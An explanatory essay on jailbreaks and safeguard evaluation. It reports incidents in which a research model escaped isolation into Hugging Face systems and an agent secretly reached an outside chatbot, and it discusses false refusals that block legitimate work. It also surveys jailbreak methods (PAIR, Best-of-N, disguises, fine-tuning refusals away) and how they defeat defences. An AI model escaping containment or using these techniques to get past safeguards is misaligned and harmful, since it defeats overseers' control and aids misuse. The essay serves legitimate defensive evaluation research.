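OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's layers of protection, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The first layer is alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach, and safeguards block dangerous requests and actions. The remaining layer is monitoring followed by a response. If one layer fails, OpenAI wants another to prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can step in.

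While a model is in training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because the model's alignment is still largely unproven. After public release, it relies more on alignment, classifiers and later investigation. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or copying a model's abilities, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. This can help catch an attacker who spreads attempts across accounts, although OpenAI gives no figure for how often it succeeds. The company also reserves some of its strongest capabilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for people it has vetted. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), outside parties test the misuse protections of its most capable models.

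OpenAI revised these measures after one of its own research models broke out of isolation in July and got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Even when monitoring works, the response can be slow. In a second incident, on September 20, a research agent found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work stopped only after another two and a half hours. OpenAI may close a suspicious customer account faster than it stopped this agent, but at ten queries a second, an automated attack could make 90,000 attempts in two and a half hours.

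## How much do cheap jailbreaks help people who want to do harm?

Getting past a filter is only worth something to an attacker if the answer is useful. Much of the concern about cheap jailbreaks rests on an argument with five steps:

1. Leading models have knowledge and skills that could help someone cause serious harm.
2. Safeguards are the main thing keeping that help from people who would misuse it.
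3. A cheap automated attack gets past the safeguards without requiring skill.
4. Once one person has a working attack, others can copy it.
5. More people can therefore cause serious harm.

FAR.AI makes most of this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which calls safeguards the main barrier for the most dangerous capabilities. The third step is only partly true, because automated attacks usually take far more skill to build than to run. The fourth is true until the provider blocks the attack. The other steps depend on how useful the model's help is and what the person could have done without it.

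### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Researchers call the extra ability a person gets from a model "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had eight weeks in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

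The trial centered on three tasks that resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people who could use models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people who could not (6.6%).

The models' safety classifiers were off and the tasks were harmless, so the participants had little need for a jailbreak. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much unrestricted access to those models helped novices, and it seems not to have helped them very much.

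However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The group with models did better on partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The data are therefore consistent with anything from models modestly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

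A later reanalysis found that wrong advice from the models had caused many of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis had recorded that 56 participants with access to models requested the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

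That is a success rate of 41% for people with a workable plan, about twice the rate in the original count. The 29 may have been better at laboratory work than the rest, so the figure might not apply to everyone. Still, it suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but this has not yet been shown.

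### Does missing lab experience protect anyone?

People who doubt that chatbots make bioweapons much easier to build often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. The trial partly supports them, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

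*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a weak defence. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this much more for growing cells than for the other core tasks, which few participants completed. Participants were also given an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The trial did not test whether a model helps people do that.

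### Stronger help on a computer

Uplift looks much larger when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026; not the team that tested the SAGE defence) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so "four times more accurate" slightly overstates the gain.

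On a test of practical virology problems, novices with access to AI models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without access and 22% for experts. But on a long virology design task, access to models made no clear difference, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper.

The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, which suggests that uplift could grow as people learn to use models well, even if the models stop improving. The models are also still improving. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test when SecureBio ran it without the external biology classifiers, counting only the questions it answered. The laboratory trial is a reason not to read too much into such scores, because the 2025 models also beat experts on tests but still gave novices wrong advice about DNA.

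Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because participants were answering test questions, many of which may never have triggered a refusal. Someone who openly asked for help with a weapon might have been refused much more often. But if innocent-looking questions can elicit useful knowledge, an attacker needs fewer jailbreaks than the argument implies.

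### What the models of 2026 add for trained scientists

In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used a version of Claude Mythos Preview without safety training made 4.3 errors on average, while those who used the older Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet.

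No participant wrote a complete procedure, and Anthropic notes that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out. The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, so the biologists added little to what it could already do.

Later that year, outside experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on biological attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet rated any of its models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

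The same tests suggest that a jailbroken model's mistakes are less likely to ruin an expert's plans than a novice's. The model made errors such as miscalculating quantities by a factor of ten, and it presented guesses as established figures. People who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward.

Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage, so it applies safeguards as if the model could. This precaution is sensible because the possible harm is so large, but it doesn't show that novices can now build such weapons.

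Greater uplift also doesn't lead to proportionally more attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Such forecasts deserve caution, since forecasters had expected 27% of the people with access to models to complete the original trial's core tasks, about five times the true rate.

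### Cyberattacks need no laboratory

An attacker who gets malicious code from a model can run it straight away, see what fails and ask the model for a correction. Many of the obstacles in the biology trials don't apply, but the attacker still has to find a target and avoid being caught.

Claude Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's June 2026 tests of skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Fable 5, the version for general customers, scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected security work and passed it to the older model.

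The gap between the two products shows how much a jailbreak could help an attacker. An attack that only persuaded Fable 5 to pass a harmful request on to Opus 4.8 would get Opus 4.8's help, which the attacker might also get by asking Opus 4.8 directly. An attack that avoided the classifiers could get much more help. These tests measure what the model can do, not what a novice could do with it, but that difference is probably smaller in hacking than in biology.

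### Are jailbroken answers any good?

A jailbreak can also make the model's answer worse. This loss is hard to measure on harmful requests, because it takes an expert to judge a bomb design and to know how good the design would have been without the jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse these questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers and graded the results.

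If $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack, then

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}.$$

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school-level maths problems. When it was jailbroken with PAIR, which rewrites the request until the model complies, only about 8% of its answers were right. That is a jailbreak tax, or relative loss of accuracy, of 91%. In one version of PAIR, Nikolić and colleagues had told the attacker model to leave the question itself unchanged, in case rewriting it lost information.

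The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied greatly among the eight kinds of attack. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, largely preserved accuracy, as did retraining the model to answer. Success rates did not predict the tax, since two attacks that worked equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a real product. They reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions, which controlled for the strange wording.

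The jailbreak tax was no smaller for larger models in these tests, which included a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Harder maths problems didn't increase it either. All the models date from 2024, however, and newer results are mixed. Claude Opus 4 lost at least a third of its accuracy under attack on Cunningham and colleagues' exam. But *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) found that a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, stayed nearly as capable as usual in biology, chemistry and coding.

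The jailbreak tax probably varies because some attacks interfere with the task more than others. A model that has to decode a message or maintain an elaborate fiction has more ways to go wrong than one that has only been given a false reason to help. Defenders therefore can't count on the tax to make a capable model useless to an attacker, particularly when the attack is simple.

Nikolić and colleagues did not test Best-of-N. A strong model can still read a request with scrambled spelling, so the jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, might be small. But a reply that the judge counts as harmful can still be wrong. Someone who wants working code can test it and keep trying until it works, but a novice with a biology question has no easy way to tell a good answer from a bad one, so even a modest loss of accuracy could be a serious obstacle.

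### How people have got past safeguards in practice

Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone attackers using models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups using them in combat and daily operations, and states using them to carry out cyberattacks. These cases show that people already seek models' help to do harm, but a person can misuse a model without jailbreaking it. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the replies contained warnings and information already public on the internet.

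The best-documented case of people defeating safeguards involved deception. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. The operators told Claude it was working for a security company on defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did most of the work, although it sometimes invented results.

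Like PAIR, this method gives the model a reason to help, but people devised it, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention an automated search for prompts. The group was also skilled and well resourced, so the case shows that a model can make capable attackers faster, but not that it can replace their skill.

An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, better supports the argument that AI help lowers the skill needed to do harm. It described a criminal who sold ransomware built with Claude and seemed unable to write or fix its main components without the model. This is one person in one field, but it is the kind of uplift the argument predicts. The criminal apparently did not use an automated jailbreak, so such attacks may add to a problem that ordinary persuasion has already created.

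There is less public evidence about biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. These requests don't show that the users received useful help or intended to act on it. The article also reports that many scientists consider current protections sufficient.

Developers' reports also cover only the misuse they noticed and chose to publish. They would not include someone who successfully used an automated attack without being detected, or someone who ran an open-weight model at home. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use automation. It does fit the simpler explanation that a good cover story is often enough.

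### When another model will answer

One model's refusal only protects the public if the person asking can't get similar help elsewhere, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a clear example of where they could. It refused every direct request that Struppek and colleagues sent about weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. But three attacks that the researchers considered within reach of someone with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

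The most successful attack took about 15 minutes because it reused, unchanged, a prompt that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes. This supports the claim that people can copy attacks but undermines the claim that they need automation, since an automated search would have saved very little effort against a target this weak.

DeepSeek can still add a filter to its own service, but it can't repair the copies that other people have downloaded. Someone with the weights can also train the refusals away. *Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier FAR.AI study, showed that this kind of training could make a DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests. The training also worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune through the companies' services.

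Criminals can get some potentially harmful work done without a jailbreak. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that an August 2026 version of the model refused none of 840 tasks involving real software vulnerabilities. The model also cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model in the test. Fireworks sells access to DeepSeek's model, so it has an interest in the comparison. Defenders also do this kind of work, so a model that never refuses it isn't necessarily unsafe.

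Closed models don't all have strong safeguards either. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five messages. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. A success rate doesn't measure how much the information would have helped, but an attacker refused by one model can try another.

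Attackers can switch between models, so one reading is that a single developer's safeguards matter less than they seem to. If DeepSeek gives nearly the same help as Claude, a jailbreak of Claude adds little to what a criminal can do, and blocking it prevents little. FAR.AI starts from the same fact and concludes that the weakest leading model people can reach sets the risk for everyone, so all developers need to meet some minimum standard.

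They differ mainly in what they take the alternatives to be worth. Let $q_A$ be the value to an attacker of the help that a well-guarded model could give, and $q_S$ the value of the best help available elsewhere for similar effort. What the attacker gains by jailbreaking the guarded model is then

$$\max(0,\; q_A - q_S).$$

If a weaker model can already do everything an attacker needs, the attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking the best model, and strengthening its safeguards makes no difference to them. Those safeguards matter a great deal when only the best model can do the job. Mythos 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 in exploit development suggests that such gaps exist, at least for a time. But a general lead on tests doesn't mean that every attacker would benefit from the better model. For example, a criminal who wants a convincing phishing email gains nothing from a model's ability to find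 obscure software flaws.

FAR.AI points out that someone who switches between services may give up, settle for a less severe crime or attract attention. A strong safeguard can therefore help even when alternatives exist, especially against impulsive or unskilled people. It helps much less against someone who already knows which model to use, and not at all against someone who runs that model privately.

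One company's safeguards also become less valuable as open-weight models improve and $q_S$ rises. A released model stays available even if its developer later regrets releasing it. The laboratory mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 models are already disappearing from 2026 models. Once an unguarded model can give equally reliable advice, a safeguard on a closed model will no longer keep that advice from a determined person, but it may have allowed some time to strengthen other protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

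## How should tests of safety training change?

If safeguards on a closed model mainly delay attackers, the developer needs to know for how long. The usual test sends each harmful request once and reports the share the model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored 99.4% on such a test in 2024, yet Best-of-N eventually got harmful help on 78% of the same requests. Most of the changes researchers propose would make a test harder to pass. One of them, counting refusals of harmless requests, stops a model from passing by refusing everything.

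### Reporting success over many attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so their best attempt matters more to them than their average one. The two measures can rank defences differently. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues sent 100 disguised harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, 100 times each. SAGE, which has the model assess a request as part of its reply, stopped 99.8% of the attempts. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta, stopped 95.6%, so it let through about 22 times as many. But the attack succeeded at least once on 12 requests with SAGE and on 10 with Llama Guard.

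The roughly 20 successes against SAGE involved 12 different requests, and the roughly 440 against Llama Guard involved 10, so SAGE's large lead disappears when each request is counted once. An attacker gains little from getting the same request answered many times. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defences, since repeating a similar test on Gemma changed the count from 15 to 8.

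The result also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, the same attack succeeded on no requests with SAGE and on nine with Llama Guard. A tester who used only that setting would have concluded that SAGE was clearly better.

SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases each request five times and takes a vote, shows the same problem with averages. It cut the share of successful attempts from about 50% to 33% on two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. But after 100 attempts, it had protected only two to four more requests in 100 than no defence. The test even favoured the defence, because the researchers showed its internal judge the undisguised request, which a real defender would not have.

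A success rate measured only at a large number of tries can also mislead. With 100 tries per request against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, the disguise succeeded on 95% of requests and scrambled spelling on 89%, so the attacks look about equally strong. But the disguise worked on half of all attempts and scrambled spelling on only 11%, so an attacker limited to two or three tries would much prefer the disguise.

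Plotting ASR@N, the success rate after N tries, against N shows both things at once. A tester can get the whole curve from one run by making $M$ attempts on every request without stopping at the first success. If $k_i$ of the attempts on request $i$ succeed, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them includes at least one success gives

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\binom{M-k_i}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}\right].$$

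If two of 100 attempts succeed, for example, ten attempts drawn at random from the 100 would include at least one success 19% of the time. Continuing after a success requires more attempts, and the formula works only for attacks whose attempts are independent.

Testers should report an attack's success rate both after ten tries and after larger numbers of tries. Few people with an ordinary account will get 10,000 tries at a well-guarded model, and under the hypothetical suspension rule described earlier, an attacker would get about ten. But a thousand people with ten tries each can make 10,000 between them, and anyone who succeeds can share the answer. Nobody can suspend a person who runs an open-weight model at home. Longer tests also detect small success probabilities that a short test would record as zero.

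A developer that relies on account suspensions could publish the full curve and mark the point at which it usually suspends an attacker. To find that point, it would have to run the attack with account monitoring switched on.

### Attacking a defence with knowledge of how it works

Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or against a standard attack not adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests reveal little about how a defence would perform against an attacker who has studied it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and chose an attack for each. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

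The team used four general methods: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes to the prompt, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows some of the results from the automated methods.

| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Success rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds specially optimised safety text to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
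| Circuit breakers | Disrupt harmful output inside the model | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Prompt injection | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76% |

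The success rate against MELON rose to 95% once the attacker knew how the defence worked. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on a fixed set of attacks. Best-of-N succeeded on only 52% of requests to a model with circuit breakers. An attack chosen for the defence may therefore expose much more than a generic one, though the two tests aren't strictly comparable.

Only two of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten dealt with prompt injection. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how researchers test defences than about how well current chat models refuse harmful requests.

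A tester who tried only the attack that a defence handles well would badly overestimate the defence. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an example using only jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed disguise succeeded on 67 of 100 requests when SAGE protected the model, but on only 13 when Llama Guard did. When Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording inside the disguise, it succeeded on 57 requests with Llama Guard and 74 with SAGE, though the change for SAGE was within the margin of error. Scrambled spelling succeeded on only 3 requests with SAGE and 16 with Llama Guard.

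Leading commercial models need this kind of testing too. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 fixed attacks on the released GPT-5.6 Sol and found no such jailbreaks. OpenAI had fixed the reported ones by then, so the results don't contradict each other. But if OpenAI had relied on fixed attacks alone, it might have missed the jailbreaks that the Institute found.

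The best argument against using such determined attackers is that their success rates don't show how much the attacks cost. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they gave some attacks information that an ordinary customer doesn't get, such as a filter's confidence score. They say they weren't measuring how hard each defence is to break. Reaching a 100% success rate might therefore cost an attacker $10 or $10,000.

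A defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster is less secure than a good cipher, but it can still be useful if it makes harmful help too expensive for most people. Testers should therefore attack with full knowledge of the defence and also report how much money and working time the attack took.

Even a strong automated attack can miss weaknesses that people find. On a selection of the defences, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. A failed automated attack therefore doesn't show that a defence is secure.

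### Giving every attack the same budget

Developers choosing which attacks to test against will look at published success rates, but researchers often measure these with different numbers of tries. In *Fair ASR*, published in August 2026, He and colleagues gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 queries to the target per request. They also gave every attack that needed an attacker model the same small one. Each reply counted as a query, even if the provider returned several at once. An attack could learn from earlier replies, but the target saw only the current prompt.

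Whether Best-of-N or TAP succeeds more often depends on the number of queries and the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N trailed TAP after five queries but led after 100. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of requests after 100 queries, compared with 54.5% for Best-of-N. Best-of-N led on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, by 92.0% to 58.0% on one and 71.0% to 22.5% on the other. Averaged over all five targets, Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3% of requests, more than every attack that uses an attacker model except ReNeLLM.

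PAIR succeeded on only 41.0% and 30.5% of requests to the gpt-oss models. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable they were to random misspelling. These models, He and colleagues suggest, refuse in such uniform language that one attack in their comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo, could learn little from the refusals. Other attacks that rely on feedback could have the same problem, but random variation doesn't use feedback.

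Attacks that use the same number of queries can require different amounts of computation, since ReNeLLM does most of its work on the attacker's side. The attacker models used by He and colleagues also had only about 7 billion parameters. This keeps the comparison between attacks fair, but it probably understates what TAP and PAIR could do with a better attacker, because Panfilov and colleagues found that success rises with the attacker's ability.

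A developer could run several kinds of attack at the same budget, rather than choosing one, and report the share of requests on which at least one succeeded. It should then count the queries of all the attacks together, because otherwise each added attack would raise the actual budget above the reported one.

### Checking the judge

More attempts per request give the judge more chances to make a mistake. As an earlier section showed, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies will report a false success on 63% of unbreakable requests after 1,000 attempts each. To keep that share below 1%, a judge whose errors are independent can wrongly flag at most one in 10,000 harmless replies when each request gets 100 attempts, and at most one in a million when each gets 10,000.

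Published judges do much worse than that on difficult replies. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared the verdicts of six judges with human verdicts on two sets of replies. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in one set and 3.9% in the other. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, did much worse. In the second set, more than a third of the replies it flagged were not jailbreaks.

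If a judge had an independent 3.9% chance of flagging each harmless reply, 100 tries would produce at least one false success on 98% of requests. The rate in real tests is probably lower, because a model often repeats nearly the same refusal, and a judge that classifies it correctly once will usually do so again. Mu's second set leaves out refusals, so the error rate measured on it is little evidence of how a judge handles them.

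The judges' ranking may be more reliable than their exact error rates. JADES and the first set of replies came from the same developers, who may have applied similar ideas about what counts as a jailbreak to both. But JADES also ranked first on the second set, which came from the developers of a rival judge.

StrongREJECT came second in accuracy on both sets. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced it because many reported jailbreaks got replies that were not refusals but were of little use. StrongREJECT first checks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is. With both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

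$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for being specific and $c$ the rating for being convincing. A vague reply therefore gets a low score even if the model seems willing to help. The paper found that earlier judges greatly overstated success compared with human reviewers, partly because jailbroken models often gave worse answers than usual.

A convincing answer can still be wrong. In the jailbreak tax experiments, models answered most maths problems incorrectly after some attacks. Similarly, a language model that rates how convincing a biology protocol sounds may miss an error that would make the protocol fail. For the most dangerous topics, a test needs either reviewers who can tell whether the instructions would work or a list, like the one FAR.AI used, of the facts a useful answer must contain.

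Disguised requests cause another kind of scoring error. Zhang and colleagues scored the same 310,000 replies with both a safety classifier and a language model that checked whether the reply fulfilled the request. The two judges agreed on 87.6% of replies. Their measured attack success rates differed by at least five percentage points in 17 experiments, and the classifier's rate was higher in 16 of them. The classifier tended to flag exchanges that repeated a harmful request without answering it.

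This could affect the rankings in *Fair ASR*, because He and colleagues used a newer version of Llama Guard as their judge. Part of the 90.7% average success rate for templates that disguise a request as a programming task may come from this error. Zhang and colleagues' own judge also needs more checking, because they compared it with human verdicts on only 100 replies, none from a Best-of-N attack.

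Human review can correct many of these mistakes, but only if the automated judge is already fairly accurate. A full Best-of-N test with 159 requests and 10,000 tries each produces about 1.6 million replies. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewers have to reject about 1,600 false flags, which takes about 27 hours at a minute each. If it wrongly flags 4%, they have to reject about 64,000, which takes more than 1,000 hours.

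When reviewers reject a reply, the attack should continue on that request, or the test will undercount successes. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the replies the judge didn't flag, since FAR.AI's checks missed 24% of real jailbreaks.

People are not perfect judges either. Three people labelled each reply in the first of Mu's data sets, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The replies may also contain material that a developer wouldn't want many people to read. Still, some human checking seems essential when an attack uses a judge's score to improve its prompts, because it can produce prompts that fool the judge rather than the model. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

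### Asking for help that would matter

A high success rate can exaggerate the danger, because many benchmark requests are mild and a judge may count even partial help as a success. SAGE's failures on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell by about two-thirds when Zhang and colleagues counted only practical, specific help. An average over different kinds of harm can also mislead. Fable 5.1, for instance, resisted cybersecurity requests far better than requests about psychological manipulation.

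Tests should report each kind of harm separately and include requests that would be dangerous to answer. But a developer can't publish a detailed list of questions about weapons without helping some attackers, and outsiders can't check a list the developer keeps secret. Government institutes and trusted outside testers can partly solve this by writing their own private lists. Mild requests are still useful for comparing attacks or finding general weaknesses, as long as nobody treats the results as a measure of how much damage an attacker could do.

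Testers can also use a severity scale to avoid counting every success equally. Anthropic published a draft of one when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad that gain is. A scale is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict but requires more judgement, so a company that rates jailbreaks of its own product should publish enough examples for others to see how it separates the levels.

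### Counting harmless requests that the model refuses

Tests of jailbreak resistance need a matching set of harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. In the audio study by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, the warning that stopped most attacks also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests.

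Anthropic's recent models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores shows part of the performance lost to safeguards. Software blogger paddo (2026), discussing Anthropic's results in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

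Better classifiers can reduce this problem without obviously weakening the defence. *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's system card, reports that the trigger rate of Anthropic's classifiers on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Measures of resistance to attack changed little, so a test that measured only resistance would not have shown most of the improvement.

Developers should also measure false refusals over whole tasks, because they add up just as an attacker's successes do. The final classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. If those refusals fell at random, an AI agent that needed 1,000 exchanges to finish a job would be refused at least once 39% of the time.

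People can disagree about which refusals are false. Anthropic's filters block requests to find security flaws in compiled programs because attackers look for such flaws more often than defenders do, even though some requesters have good reasons. These blocks are correct under Anthropic's policy, but an honest security researcher would count them as false refusals. A company could also lower its reported rate of false refusals just by changing its policy. Reporting two refusal rates would be clearer, one for plainly harmless requests and one for borderline requests that the company has chosen to block.

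Results for Claude Opus 5.5 show why tests should report the rates for harmful and harmless requests together, since either alone would give the wrong impression. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards in the versions customers use. It helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

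### What current system cards report

AI companies publish most of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, describes a test adapted from StrongREJECT that inserted known jailbreaks into requests the model should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from September 2026, describes two more demanding tests.

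One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to make training data, which helps show whether the training works on unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI had told the attackers to jailbreak its earlier models, so, as it acknowledges, those models were bound to do badly. The same bias may account for some of the rise in refusals, from 59% to 91.5%, that OpenAI reported in its cyber jailbreak tests.

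The other test comes close to what researchers have asked for. Attackers converse with the model and adapt to its replies. For each $n$, OpenAI plots how often the model withstands all of the first $n$ attacks, which equals $1-\text{ASR@}n$. It also kept these attackers out of the model's training. Astra did better than earlier models. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI charts safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both.

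For prompt injection, OpenAI still reports an average. Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement that cut the failure rate by a factor of 18. But if every query had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed 19% of the time. The attacker's actual success rate could be much lower if most failures come from a few scenarios, but an average can't show whether they do.

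OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect the product. This is the right way to measure safety training, but it doesn't show how many attempts a customer would need to get past all the safeguards. The jailbreak section gives no matching curve for the complete product. It also doesn't report how often the automated graders make mistakes, which matters more as the number of attempts grows.

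Anthropic's cards from September 2026 report results for single requests, longer conversations and harmless requests. In these tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances. Tests like these can detect a decline in ordinary behaviour, but they don't measure resistance to repeated attempts.

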